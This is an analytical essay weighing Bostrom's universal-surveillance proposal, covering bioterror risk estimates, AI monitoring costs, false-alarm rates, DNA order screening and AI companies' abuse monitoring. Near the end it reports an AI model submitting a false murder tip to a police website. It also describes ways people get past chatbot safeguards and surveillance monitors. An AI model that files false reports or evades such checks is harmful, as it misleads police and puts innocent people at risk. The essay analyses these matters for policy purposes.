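Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, separately estimates how many people could engineer a virus to start an epidemic, alone or in very small groups, and how many would try. About 89,000 people could do it now, on this estimate, and the share who would try each year is about 0.3 per million among people with laboratory biology doctorates, 0.03 per million among those with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 per million among others. Together these give a 0.15 per cent chance per year of such an epidemic. A panel of six specialists and five expert forecasters estimated about 0.1 per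 cent. These are judgements about something that has never happened, and the 90 per cent range is 0.02 to 1.4 per cent. The epidemic Righetti considers would kill about 2.5 million people, far short of civilizational devastation. Still, all three rates are well below the one in a million per year used in the 3.8-year calculation, and the higher rate among biologists is a reason not to assume that skilled people are the least likely to try.

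The table shows how far each factor would have to fall for the sceptic to be right. The first row is the earlier example, with 8,200 willing people, all of them able, and one success per thousand attempts. Each later row lowers one factor and keeps the other two the same.

| Chance of no success | Willing people (m) | People able (a) | Success rate (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 per cent (start) | 8,200 | 8.2 billion | 1 in 1,000 |
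| 50 per cent | about 690 | about 690 million | 1 in 12,000 |
| 90 per cent | about 105 | about 105 million | 1 in 78,000 |
| 99 per cent | about 10 | about 10 million | 1 in 800,000 |

For a 99 per cent chance that no attempt succeeds, one of the three factors would have to fall about 800-fold, or all three a little over ninefold each. If the people willing to cause mass destruction tried again every year, even a 99 per cent chance each year that they all fail would leave only about a 37 per cent chance that none succeeds in a century.

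It is hard to believe that only ten people in the world would use such a weapon, so the objection that few people want a catastrophe does not show that the easy nukes world, or one with an equally easy pathogen, would survive. The objection that few people would be able to cause a catastrophe is much stronger. If only 180,000 people had the means, each had a one-in-a-million chance of being willing, and one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the chance that nobody would succeed would be 99.98 per cent. The world could therefore survive a weapon that takes rare skill, even if Bostrom is right about human motives.

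An attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how many separate steps they have to get right. Someone with a 50% chance at each step would complete three steps in one attempt out of eight, ten steps in about one out of a thousand, and twenty steps in about one out of a million. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological attacks, finds that when an attack takes many steps, the most likely culprit is a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely culprits.

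This gives some support to Al Mauroni's complaint, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, that people worried about AI pay too much attention to pandemics started at home by amateurs. He quotes two specialists who think the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and organized terrorist groups dangerously under-examined. They are probably right while attacks remain difficult. But the risk from individuals could grow without anyone becoming more violent. Righetti estimates that AI able to teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack could raise the number of people capable of engineering a virus from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic would rise less steeply, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, because most of the newly capable people would be less inclined to try than the biologists who can already do it.

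## How would AI watch everyone, and at what price?

If a few hundred people would use a weapon that is easy to make, the police have to find them beforehand among more than eight billion others. Bostrom sketches how they might do this with a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. He gave its parts Orwellian names as a reminder that a government could put such a system to very different uses.

### From the camera to the arrest

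In Bostrom's sketch, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. People may take it off only where other sensors cover them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. Nothing like this exists in 2026. A phone reveals its owner's location and online activity, but it spends much of the day in a pocket, where its camera is covered. Police body cameras record more, but their batteries last roughly one shift. Bostrom mentions camera glasses as an alternative. They seem more likely to catch on because people might want them for other reasons. Indoors, Wi-Fi can also act as a sensor. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) points to research that reconstructs people's posture from how their bodies disturb the signal.

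The tag uploads encrypted video and sound continuously. At one megabit per second, which gives a mediocre picture, each person's tag would upload nearly four terabytes a year. Many cities could build networks to carry that, but roughly a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet. A tag that analyzed some of the data itself would need to send much less.

Software then classifies what the wearer is doing, using hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. This step has improved the most since 2019. General-purpose AI models now accept video and sound and describe the scene in words, so engineers no longer have to build a separate detector for every suspicious act. Telling a rare, dangerous act from innocent ones that look the same is hard. A model may recognize that someone is using a pipette but have no way to see what is in it.

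When the software finds something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a huge office open day and night, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The number of officers needed depends almost entirely on the number of alarms. If an officer spends five minutes on each alarm and works 1,800 hours a year, one alarm per person per year would require about 380,000 officers worldwide, and one per person per day about 139 million.

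Bostrom's alternative is to send an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens and alert the authorities if at least ten of them think it needs investigating. This needs fewer officers but far more human attention. At one alarm per person per year, everyone would have to judge 100 clips a year.

A second, stronger AI model could dismiss most false alarms before a person saw them. The remaining human check might then become a formality. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems used in six countries and found that human oversight can fail simply because a system's operators don't follow the rules for it.

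Finally, the officer can speak through the tag to ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a rapid-response unit or a drone. Someone who ignores repeated warnings may face arrest. AI can already hold the conversation. Google sells a voice model for live dialogue at about two cents a minute. Some American police forces also send drones to emergency calls. But an arrest still requires human officers close enough to arrive in time, and AI has done little to reduce their cost.

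### Why human attention was the bottleneck

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, relied mostly on people to watch the population. It had about 91,000 employees at its height. By 1989 it also had some 189,000 unofficial collaborators, about one for every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. The collaborators infiltrated opposition groups and reported on colleagues, friends and fellow pupils. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the country's population as 16 million, so employees and informers together made up about one person in 57. The same ratio today would require more than 140 million people worldwide, about as many as the Panopticon would need if it raised one alarm per person per day.

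Even the Stasi could not watch most people most of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so watching one person around the clock takes nearly five full-time workers, and no society has enough people to do this for everyone.

Technology first made it cheaper to collect information. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what American federal agents would pay to track a suspect secretly for 28 days, the same period as in a Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker. Following the suspect with five cars cost $275 an hour, nearly all of it wages, or $184,800 in total. A GPS device cost 36 cents an hour, and the cheapest phone company's location service cost four cents an hour, or $30 in total. Soltani argued, in remarks quoted in the IAPP's *Tracking equipment keeps getting cheaper, study finds*, that high costs had once given people some protection from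 large-scale surveillance and that cheap tracking had essentially removed it.

He was right about collection, but the estimates leave out the cost of reviewing the data. A list of everywhere a suspect has been is useful only if somebody studies it. James Ball worked as a journalist on Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), Ball recalls that the NSA's director wanted to "collect it all", but the agency could not analyse that much data in real time. London has cameras everywhere, but mostly nobody watches the footage.

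AI removes much of this limit because millions of copies of one model can each examine a different feed. A government can then examine everyone before deciding who is interesting enough to justify an analyst's time.

### Was $140 a year under 1 per cent of world output?

Bostrom wrote that if monitoring one person cost around $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He chose $140 as an example of what the price might fall to and did not estimate what the system would cost.

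Monitoring all 7.7 billion people alive in 2019 would have cost about $1.08 trillion. World output that year was $88.5 trillion at market exchange rates, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), so the cost would have been 1.2 per cent of output. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, output was $140.6 trillion and the cost 0.8 per cent. Bostrom's claim therefore holds only at purchasing power parity. Market rates seem more suitable for cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, while purchasing power parity is more suitable for the wages of local officers.

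At $140 a person, watching 8.2 billion people in 2026 would cost about $1.15 trillion. The IMF projects world output of $126.3 trillion at market rates and $222.8 trillion at purchasing power parity, so the cost would be 0.9 or 0.5 per cent of output. Both shares are now below 1 per cent, but much of the fall since 2019 is due to inflation. The IMF's growth rates imply that real output at market rates rose by only about 19 per cent between 2019 and 2026. If the $140 were adjusted for inflation since 2019, the cost would still be about 1.1 per cent of output at market rates.

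Bostrom also suggests that the system would plausibly pay for itself at this price, because it could nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. Those savings depend on the system working as intended.

### What a current model would charge

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, sound or image. According to Google's developer guide *Media resolution*, its Gemini 3 and 4 models use 25 tokens for each second of audio and 70 for each ordinary video frame, which is enough detail for most action-recognition tasks. In August 2026 Google charged $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens for its low-cost Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite model.

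The estimate below assumes that the model examines one person's audio and video day and night, with the video sampled at one frame per second. Once a minute, it receives 500 tokens of instructions and writes a 20-token verdict.

| Item | Tokens per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, 25 tokens per second | 788 million | $237 |
| Video, 70 tokens per second | 2,208 million | $662 |
| Instructions, 500 tokens per minute | 263 million | $79 |
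| Verdicts, 20 tokens per minute | 11 million | $26 |
| Total | 3,269 million | about $1,000 |

This comes to about 11 cents an hour, whereas Bankston and Soltani put an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour. It is still seven times Bostrom's $140, before anyone has paid for the tags, the network, the storage or the officers. The result also depends heavily on how closely the model looks:

| Change to the estimate | Cost per person | Share of 2026 world output, market rates |
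|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | 6.5 per cent |
| One frame every ten seconds | $410 | 2.6 per cent |
| Sound only | $340 | 2.2 per cent |
| Frames sharp enough to read small text | $3,000 | 19 per cent |
| A stronger model, Gemini 3.6 Flash | $5,000 | 32 per cent |
| A filter in the tag passes on a tenth of the day | $100 | 0.65 per cent |

Filtering seems to be the only one of these changes that brings the price below $140. A simple program in the tag could discard sleep, silence and hours at a desk, and send the rest to the larger model. But nobody would examine the discarded recordings, and the program might discard someone quietly growing bacteria along with someone washing up. The more expensive settings might also matter most for catching a poisoner or a bomb-maker, since reading the label on a bottle takes four times as many tokens per frame.

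These are list prices, and a government running its own computers could avoid the seller's profit margin. Google also halves the price for work that can wait, although that discount wouldn't help with stopping an attack in progress. But the full system would process about 27 quintillion tokens a year, more than a government could simply order at list prices, and building the data centres and power stations might push costs up at first.

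The price trend favours Bostrom. Google Cloud offered the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash for non-urgent work at a promotional $0.375 per million input tokens until the end of 2026, half what it charged for Gemini 3.6 Flash on the same terms in August. If prices for a given level of ability keep falling, examining every waking minute could cost less than $140 within a few years. The tags and the police would then probably account for most of the cost.

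### What governments already use

No country runs the whole chain, but several run large parts of it. Chinese cities have dense networks of street cameras with facial recognition. Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines records from checkpoints, cameras and phones and flags people for officers to investigate. It is the closest existing system to the middle of Bostrom's chain, where software chooses whom a human should look at. But it relies mostly on database records and cannot see what people do with their hands at home.

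American surveillance is more scattered. Federal agencies buy data in bulk from commercial sellers, and police forces use networks of cameras that read licence plates, notably Flock Safety's. By searching the records of many cameras, police can reconstruct a car's journey without an officer having followed it. Ball cites a case in which police used Flock to follow a man across state lines and create a pretext for searching his car for cannabis.

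In Britain, police park vans with live facial recognition cameras in busy places. Software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop someone. Unlike the Panopticon, police use these vans to find people they are already looking for, so the vans would miss an attacker unknown to the police.

AI also makes it easier to identify people who post anonymously. Ball points out that logging in to a delivery service with an X account just once, or connecting a TikTok account to a shop for a discount, can link an anonymous account to a real name and perhaps a home address. Agencies can find these links in data they have legally bought.

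Language models threaten the anonymity of people who have never made that mistake. A model can search years of anonymous posts for hints about the writer's job, town and habits, look for people who fit, and compare their writing with the posts. A patient investigator could always do this for one account, but a model can do it for thousands. Any match is only probable, and a wrong one could lead the police to an innocent person.

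Ball concludes that only policy and budgets now prevent all-pervasive surveillance. That is close to true of streets, phones and social media, where the sensors are already in place, but much less true of kitchens, garages and private laboratories, which Bostrom's standard also requires covering. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, told Ball that individual rights currently survive through "the good fortune of incompetence". If so, better software could weaken those rights without new laws or cameras.

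### Gradual drift or a crash programme

Bostrom describes two ways a society might reach full coverage. In the first, it drifts there as companies and governments collect data for separate reasons. Companies want to target advertisements, set individual prices or run useful apps. Governments want to catch child abusers and small-scale terrorists, and authoritarian ones also want to suppress opposition. Each step seems convenient or hard to oppose, until "one more turn of the screw" produces the Panopticon.

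*AI and Leviathan* adds a reason why monitoring might spread even if few people are dangerous. Fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have a peanut allergy, yet many shared places ban peanuts for everyone. In the same way, a small number of people misusing AI could lead shops, parks and offices to adopt airport-style monitoring.

The licence-plate networks and data purchases fit this account well. But drift leaves gaps wherever people can opt out, which matters a great deal for Type-1 threats. Someone planning an attack can leave their phone at home, pay cash and refuse to buy camera glasses. Convenience might lead nearly everyone to carry sensors nearly all the time, but a government would have to compel the rest, who might well include the people it most needed to watch.

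The second route is a crash programme after a shock. Bostrom thinks that if easy nukes had destroyed a few great cities, the public would probably support urgent action to set up universal surveillance. It might even support locking up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack. At that threshold, 99 innocent people would be detained for every person who would have attempted one.

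The attacks of 11 September 2001 are a small real example. The United States soon passed the Patriot Act and paid for new high-tech surveillance. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that fear of Islamist terrorism later subsided, but the security measures remained and governments turned some of them against domestic threats. A shock can therefore start the drift as well as replace it.

Building the system would take much longer than passing a law. Factories make a little over a billion smartphones a year, so making a tag for everyone would take about seven years at that rate. Turning existing phones into trackers would be faster but would show much less. Bostrom also mentions a partial version in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. If the list held 1 per cent of the world's population, running the model at $1,000 per person a year would cost about $82 billion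 annually, which governments could afford now. This partial version would protect only against attackers whom someone had already put on the list.

A crash programme would also work only if the disaster left time to respond. Easy nukes would destroy cities one at a time, and each explosion would strengthen the case for surveillance. A pathogen able to kill billions from a single release might give no warning. Bostrom accepts that governments may never be willing to act without clear evidence of the danger.

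## Would watching everyone stop attacks?

Even if governments built the Panopticon in time and could afford to run it, some attacks would get past it. Bostrom notes that intercepting an attack requires time, preparations that someone can observe, and a way to tell those preparations from innocent behaviour.

Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas programme would have been easy to see, because the cult bought chemicals in bulk, built a plant to make sarin, and needed many people. Encryption would not hide much from the Panopticon, because cameras in the room would show whatever people typed and read. But cameras can't record what a trained virologist already knows, and someone who needs only that knowledge and a few evenings in the laboratory leaves little to observe.

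Visible preparations can still look innocent. In the easy nukes world, glaziers and electricians would handle bomb ingredients all day.

The FBI's pursuit of Najibullah Zazi in 2009 shows how much police work has to fit into a few days. On 6 and 7 September, the NSA intercepted emails in which an unknown person in the United States urgently asked an al-Qaeda courier how to mix explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Zazi, who lived near Denver, and began watching his home around the clock. On 9 September he began driving to New York, where he planned to bomb the subway, and he arrived the next day. By then more than 100 agents from the Denver office were on the case, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Zazi gave up after learning that the authorities were watching him. If an easy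 nuke took five minutes to assemble, it would go off before a reviewer could finish a ten-minute check of the footage that raised the alarm.

### The false-alarm problem

Suppose software checks all 8.2 billion people, and 8,200 of them, Bostrom's one in a million, are plotting an attack. It flags 99.9 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It misses about eight plotters and flags about 8.2 million innocent people, or about 1,000 for each plotter.

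The test is accurate but gives a poor result because plotters are so rare. Before the check, the odds that a given person is a plotter are one to a million. The software flags 99.9 per cent of plotters and 0.1 per cent of innocent people, so a flag multiplies those odds by 999, which raises them only to about one to 1,000. To reach even odds, the software would have to be a million times as likely to flag a plotter as an innocent person.

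The table gives results for lower false-alarm rates. The last column assumes that the software checks everyone once a day and reviewers spend ten minutes on each alarm and work eight-hour shifts.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | False alarms per check | False alarms per plotter | Reviewers on duty each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 8.2 million | 1,000 | 170,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | 820,000 | 100 | 17,000 |
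| 0.001 per cent | 82,000 | 10 | 1,700 |
| 0.0001 per cent | 8,200 | 1 | 170 |

The world could find enough reviewers. Even 170,000 is fewer than the number of unofficial collaborators the Stasi had in East Germany alone. Dealing with the people who still look suspicious after a ten-minute review would be much harder. If one false alarm in a thousand survived the review, the police would have 8,200 new innocent suspects every day. Investigating just one day's suspects the way the FBI investigated Zazi would take more than 820,000 agents.

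### Detaining people on weak evidence

The police could skip most of that investigation by locking suspects up. Bostrom thinks that after losing a few cities, the public might accept a hundred innocent detainees per plotter. To stay within that ratio, the software could wrongly flag at most 0.01 per cent of innocent people. At that rate, the police would detain 820,000 innocent people, equal to about 7 per cent of the world's current prison population. Many people might think that well worth it to avoid losing more cities.

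But this total assumes a single check. A daily check with the same error rate would flag 820,000 innocent people every day. If each check flagged different people, the total would be about 300 million in a year. To limit the total to a hundred innocent people per plotter over a year, each daily check could wrongly flag only about one person in 3.65 million. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, among them chemists, farmers and pest controllers. Fewer people would then be detained, but everyone in some occupations would be at risk of prison.

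The probabilities would also be hard to check. To find out whether one in a hundred people rated at a 1 per cent risk would attack, a government would have to leave some of them free and wait, because if it detained them all, it could not see how many would have attacked.

Bostrom also mentions a milder policy, which bars people under weak suspicion from the equipment and materials needed to make a weapon. An innocent biologist might then lose access to a laboratory but not go to prison. This would work for a weapon that needs special equipment, but not for one made from glass, metal and batteries.

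### What better AI could change

Better AI would help most just after an alarm. A second model could look up what the person had bought, watch them for another week or ask them what they were doing. If it cleared 99.9 per cent of the innocent people flagged and still flagged nearly all the plotters, the 8.2 million false alarms in the first example would fall to 8,200, or one for each plotter.

A second model would need new evidence to tell plotters from the innocent people the first model flagged. If the first model flags a microbiologist for growing bacteria late at night, a more capable model watching the same footage has the same evidence. When plotters and innocent people look alike, the software flags both at the same rate, so an alarm doesn't change the probability that someone is a plotter. A better model can't fix this, but a different kind of evidence might, such as a sample of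 the bacteria.

More data can even make matters worse. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that compares everyone with 1,000 suspicious indicators, such as having been near the scene of a crime. An innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one. If the system flags anyone who matches at least 15, it will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million, because the average innocent person matches five by chance and a few match many more. Those matches can look like proof of guilt because the chance of an innocent person matching 15 particular indicators is about three in 10³⁵, but the system counts any 15 of the 1,000.

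If the system doubled its indicators to 2,000 and kept the threshold at 15, it would flag about 83,500 innocent people per million, 370 times as many. Similarly, someone who matches indicators twice as often as other people, perhaps because they live in a heavily policed district, is 370 times as likely to be flagged.

Pollanen concludes that beyond a certain scale, no change of threshold or algorithm can prevent failure. This seems too strong, because the model covers only innocent people and leaves out missed plotters. With 2,000 indicators and a threshold of 30, the system would flag fewer than one innocent person per million, but it would miss a plotter who matched only 20 indicators. A system that weighed the indicators instead of counting them should also do better.

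A government could not easily find out how many plotters its system misses. No one has examples of successful world-ending plots to train the software on or test it with. Officials could stage fake plots, but the software would have to catch about 3,000 in a row before they could be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in a thousand. Even then, actors might not behave like real plotters.

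The European Union already screens air passengers by comparing their booking records with police databases and secret criteria. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) note in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* that this would produce about 500,000 false alarms a year even if it were 99.9 per cent accurate. A person must check every match before the police act on it. The EU's highest court relies on that safeguard, but outsiders can't judge how well it works because the system's real accuracy is secret.

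The public may not object much. Wernick and colleagues surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland and estimated that they would accept false alarms for 14.7 per cent of air passengers and 9.7 per cent of sea passengers. Finns have unusually high trust in their police, so people elsewhere might accept far fewer. The researchers also suspect that people find it hard to consider harm to other people's privacy.

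### What surveillance has achieved so far

Cameras reduce some kinds of crime. The College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)* summarizes a review of 76 studies that compared places with and without cameras. Drug crime was 20 per cent lower where there were cameras, and vehicle and property crime were each 14 per cent lower. The cameras had no significant overall effect on violent crime or disorder. Only six of the 50 studies that checked whether crime had moved elsewhere found evidence that it had.

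Cameras had a significant effect on crime only when somebody actively watched them, according to the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's *CCTV surveillance found to be a key tool in crime prevention*. This is encouraging for the Panopticon because AI could watch every camera. But the risk of arrest deters thieves and drug dealers more than it would deter a mass killer who expects to die.

Stopping attacks that could end civilization also requires a higher success rate than stopping theft. Police who cut car theft by 14 per cent have done well, and they can still catch many of the remaining thieves afterwards. A system that stopped 14 per cent of 8,200 plotters would leave about 7,050 free to attack. Police can also learn from their mistakes because they see so many thefts, which they could not do after a plot that ended civilization.

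Trials of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will be involved, have had mixed results. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) found that patrols guided by an algorithm reduced crime in Los Angeles by an average of 7.4 per cent. Some of the researchers had a stake in the company that sold the software. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, by the research institute RAND found no statistically significant reduction in property crime.

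The Panopticon would have to predict the behaviour of individuals, as police in Chicago tried to do in 2013. They listed 426 people they thought especially likely to be involved in shootings. Of the 405 people murdered in the city over the following year, only three were on the list. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found in *Predictions Put into Practice* that people on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting than similar people who weren't on it, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. Finding plotters would be harder, because Chicago had about 150 murder victims per million residents that year, compared with Bostrom's one plotter per million. But the list was an early attempt, and current AI could use far more information about each person.

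Facial recognition has been much more accurate. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live cameras scanned more than three million faces and raised ten false alerts. At that rate, scanning everyone in the world once would produce only about 26,000 false alerts. But matching faces to a watchlist is much easier than recognizing an unknown plotter.

The NSA's collection of American phone records came closer to testing whether watching everyone would reveal unknown plotters. The agency gathered the numbers, times and lengths of nearly all calls handled by certain companies. Analysts could start from a suspect's number and trace contacts up to three steps away. After Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 surveillance successes, 12 of which involved these records.

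The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency with access to classified material, examined all 12 cases. It knew of no case in which the records had directly helped discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. They had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, a man in San Diego who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab but was not planning an attack. In five cases the records were useful because they indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no links to the United States.

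A narrower programme that replaced it did little better. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later found that the NSA had received 434 million records relating to more than 19 million phone numbers in 2018 alone. The programme produced 15 intelligence reports in about four years, and only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one of them, the FBI vetted a person and took no further action (Setzer, 2020, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report*). The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation. The board attributed the poor results partly to changes in technology since the first programme began.

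These failures suggest that an agency can't find unknown plotters just by collecting everyone's data. The NSA found Zazi's emails because it was already monitoring the courier he wrote to. But the failures don't prove that cameras and microphones would fail too, because phone records show who called whom but not what they said or did.

### Evasion, insiders and holdouts

Plotters would adapt to the Panopticon. They could split the work into steps that each look innocent, or do it as part of a job that explains it. They could also try to feed their tags fake video, which AI has made much easier to produce. On a busy street, footage from other people's tags would show that the video was fake, but in an empty garage there might be no other footage to compare it with. Or they could set off thousands of false alarms and act while the reviewers were busy.

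Insiders are harder to stop because their work gives them a reason to handle dangerous things. Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, worked with anthrax at an army laboratory. American institutions must now assess staff who have access to dangerous pathogens, and federal agencies vet them too. Bostrom argues that countries don't coordinate such rules, so a plotter can look for a laboratory in a laxer country. He also argues that the rules focus on samples of microbes, although information and technology are increasingly the greater danger.

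Some of the people running the Panopticon might themselves want to carry out attacks. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there is about a 16 per cent chance that a workforce of 170,000 reviewers includes at least one. The risk could be higher, because anyone planning an attack would have a good reason to apply for the job. An engineer who could secretly exempt people from monitoring would be more dangerous than a reviewer.

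A single country that refused to join could undo much of the benefit. Germany has about 1 per cent of the world's people, so on Bostrom's figure it would have about 80 plotters, ten times as many as the software in the first example would miss worldwide. Plotters from other countries could also move there. Bostrom compares a country that refused safeguards against a single-release pathogen to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Other states could search travellers at the border, but they might not detect a pathogen in someone who had infected himself.

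Automated reporting would add errors of its own. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages (Fortune, 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved*). The company told the police on 7 October, more than 11 weeks later (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*).

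The model was not part of a police reporting system, so the incident doesn't show how often such a system would make mistakes. The delay is more worrying. If a company can take months to find and report one false tip from its own model, a government that received millions of automated reports might struggle to notice a fault that affected thousands of them, and might detain someone before it did.

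### Which attacks could it stop?

Surveillance would work best against attacks that take weeks to prepare and need equipment that few people have an innocent reason to own. If an amateur tried to engineer a virus in a garage, for example, the system could detect the equipment arriving, and the police would have time to visit and take samples.

Easy nukes might also be manageable if they took hours to build and the finished arrangement of glass and metal looked unusual. If there were 8,200 bombers and the system stopped 99.9 per cent of them, about eight would succeed. If each killed everyone in a city of ten million, 80 million people would die, or about 1 per cent of the world's population. This is far below the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of civilizational devastation.

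If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, the same eight missed plotters would destroy civilization if every attempt worked. If only one attempt in a thousand worked, all eight would probably fail, but with 8,200 new plotters every year, civilization would have only about a 44 per cent chance of lasting a century. Surveillance could therefore protect civilization only if the pathogen remained hard to make or the system missed far fewer than one plotter in a thousand.

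Universal surveillance would be least effective against weapons that take minutes to assemble from ordinary objects and against scientists who could make a pathogen during a normal working day. The police would arrive too late to stop someone using such a weapon, and even years of laboratory footage might not distinguish an attacker from their colleagues.

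## Could narrower checks and better defences be enough?

The police wouldn't have to watch everyone if every attacker needed the same few things and access to them could be controlled. Engineering a virus takes DNA, laboratory equipment and a good deal of knowledge, and companies or governments can guard each of these at its source. As partial protection against biological threats, Bostrom suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and monitoring them at work, discouraging amateur biology by requiring licences, and limiting access to some of the newest instruments and information. He would also rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anybody buy a machine that makes it.

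Narrow checks produce fewer false alarms because they cover fewer innocent people. Suppose 100 plotters have to buy DNA from companies with 100,000 customers. Software that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent people would flag about 100 innocent customers, one for each plotter. Applied to the whole world, the same software flagged about 1,000 innocent people for each plotter.

Vetting staff helps most in the first years after a dangerous discovery, when perhaps only specialists in one kind of laboratory can use it. Bostrom thinks closer screening of job applicants could then make "a meaningful dent" in the risk, and governments could use the time to prepare other protections before amateurs learn the technique. Easy nukes would allow no such period, because the ingredients are already in every home.

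### Screening DNA orders

Most laboratories buy long stretches of DNA from specialist companies. The customer sends a sequence, and the company builds the molecule and posts it. Companies that screen their orders use software to compare each sequence with databases of genes from dangerous pathogens and toxins. The software also compares the proteins the sequences encode, because different DNA can produce the same protein. If it finds a match, a biologist decides whether the sequence is hazardous or is a harmless gene that many microbes share. The company also checks who the customer is, whether they work for a real institution and why they want the sequence.

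At the start of 2026, screening orders for synthetic DNA was still voluntary for most companies. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with roughly 80 per cent of the world's commercial capacity, follow a common screening protocol. The US government tried to use its research grants to get other companies to screen. Its 2024 framework told scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, with the minimum due to fall to 50 in October 2026. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Britain's guidance isn't binding either, but the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025.

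Even companies that screen can miss a great deal. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT tested 38 suppliers by ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. No single fragment was dangerous, and each company sees only its own orders, which makes such purchases harder to catch.

AI can also design proteins that no database contains. Microsoft researchers used protein-design software to rewrite 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins, producing more than 70,000 variants, and found that existing screening programs missed many of them. After their developers updated them, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the variants most likely to work. The researchers designed and tested the variants only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. But it is mildly encouraging that the developers updated the programs before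 anyone was known to have exploited the weakness.

Desktop synthesis machines are harder to control. Manufacturers can build in screening, but owners can tamper with it in private. This is the best argument for Bostrom's preference for a few monitored suppliers, though that arrangement would also give those suppliers a lot of power over biological research.

### AI companies as a checkpoint

A would-be attacker without a virologist's training might ask an AI model for help. If only a few companies offered models that could provide it, those companies could refuse dangerous requests and watch for the people making them.

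OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company tries to do this with ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, but to answer neutral questions about subjects such as history, leaving out operational detail. Someone might still get help by posing as a researcher or splitting a request into innocent-looking questions. Software therefore scans what users write for signs of harm, including patterns that appear only over a long conversation or across several conversations.

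When the software flags an account, trained staff read the messages in context. They can dismiss the alarm, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. A ban may extend to the person's other accounts, and users can appeal. If the investigators find an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI tells the police.

This is a small version of the chain in Bostrom's Panopticon. It covers only what people type into one company's products, so it is much less intrusive but also misses much more.

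A banned user can try to come back under another name, which is one reason for identity checks. Since 2025 OpenAI has asked organizations to verify a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through its developer service. Companies can also stage access, giving a new model first to vetted users, such as security firms that need it to fix software. This gives defenders a head start, but it favours established institutions over students, amateurs and researchers in countries where the company has few contacts.

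Bans have disrupted organized groups without necessarily stopping them. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) reports on two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had closed. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and had used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents. But they also employed local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and much of what the centre published was those employees' own research, which could have continued without ChatGPT.

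Groups can also switch to other companies' models. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI noted that the groups it caught increasingly seemed to be using several models. One propaganda operation, probably Russian, had come back after an earlier disruption and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video generator. AI companies could share the names of people they ban, but the more they shared, the more their separate checks would resemble general surveillance.

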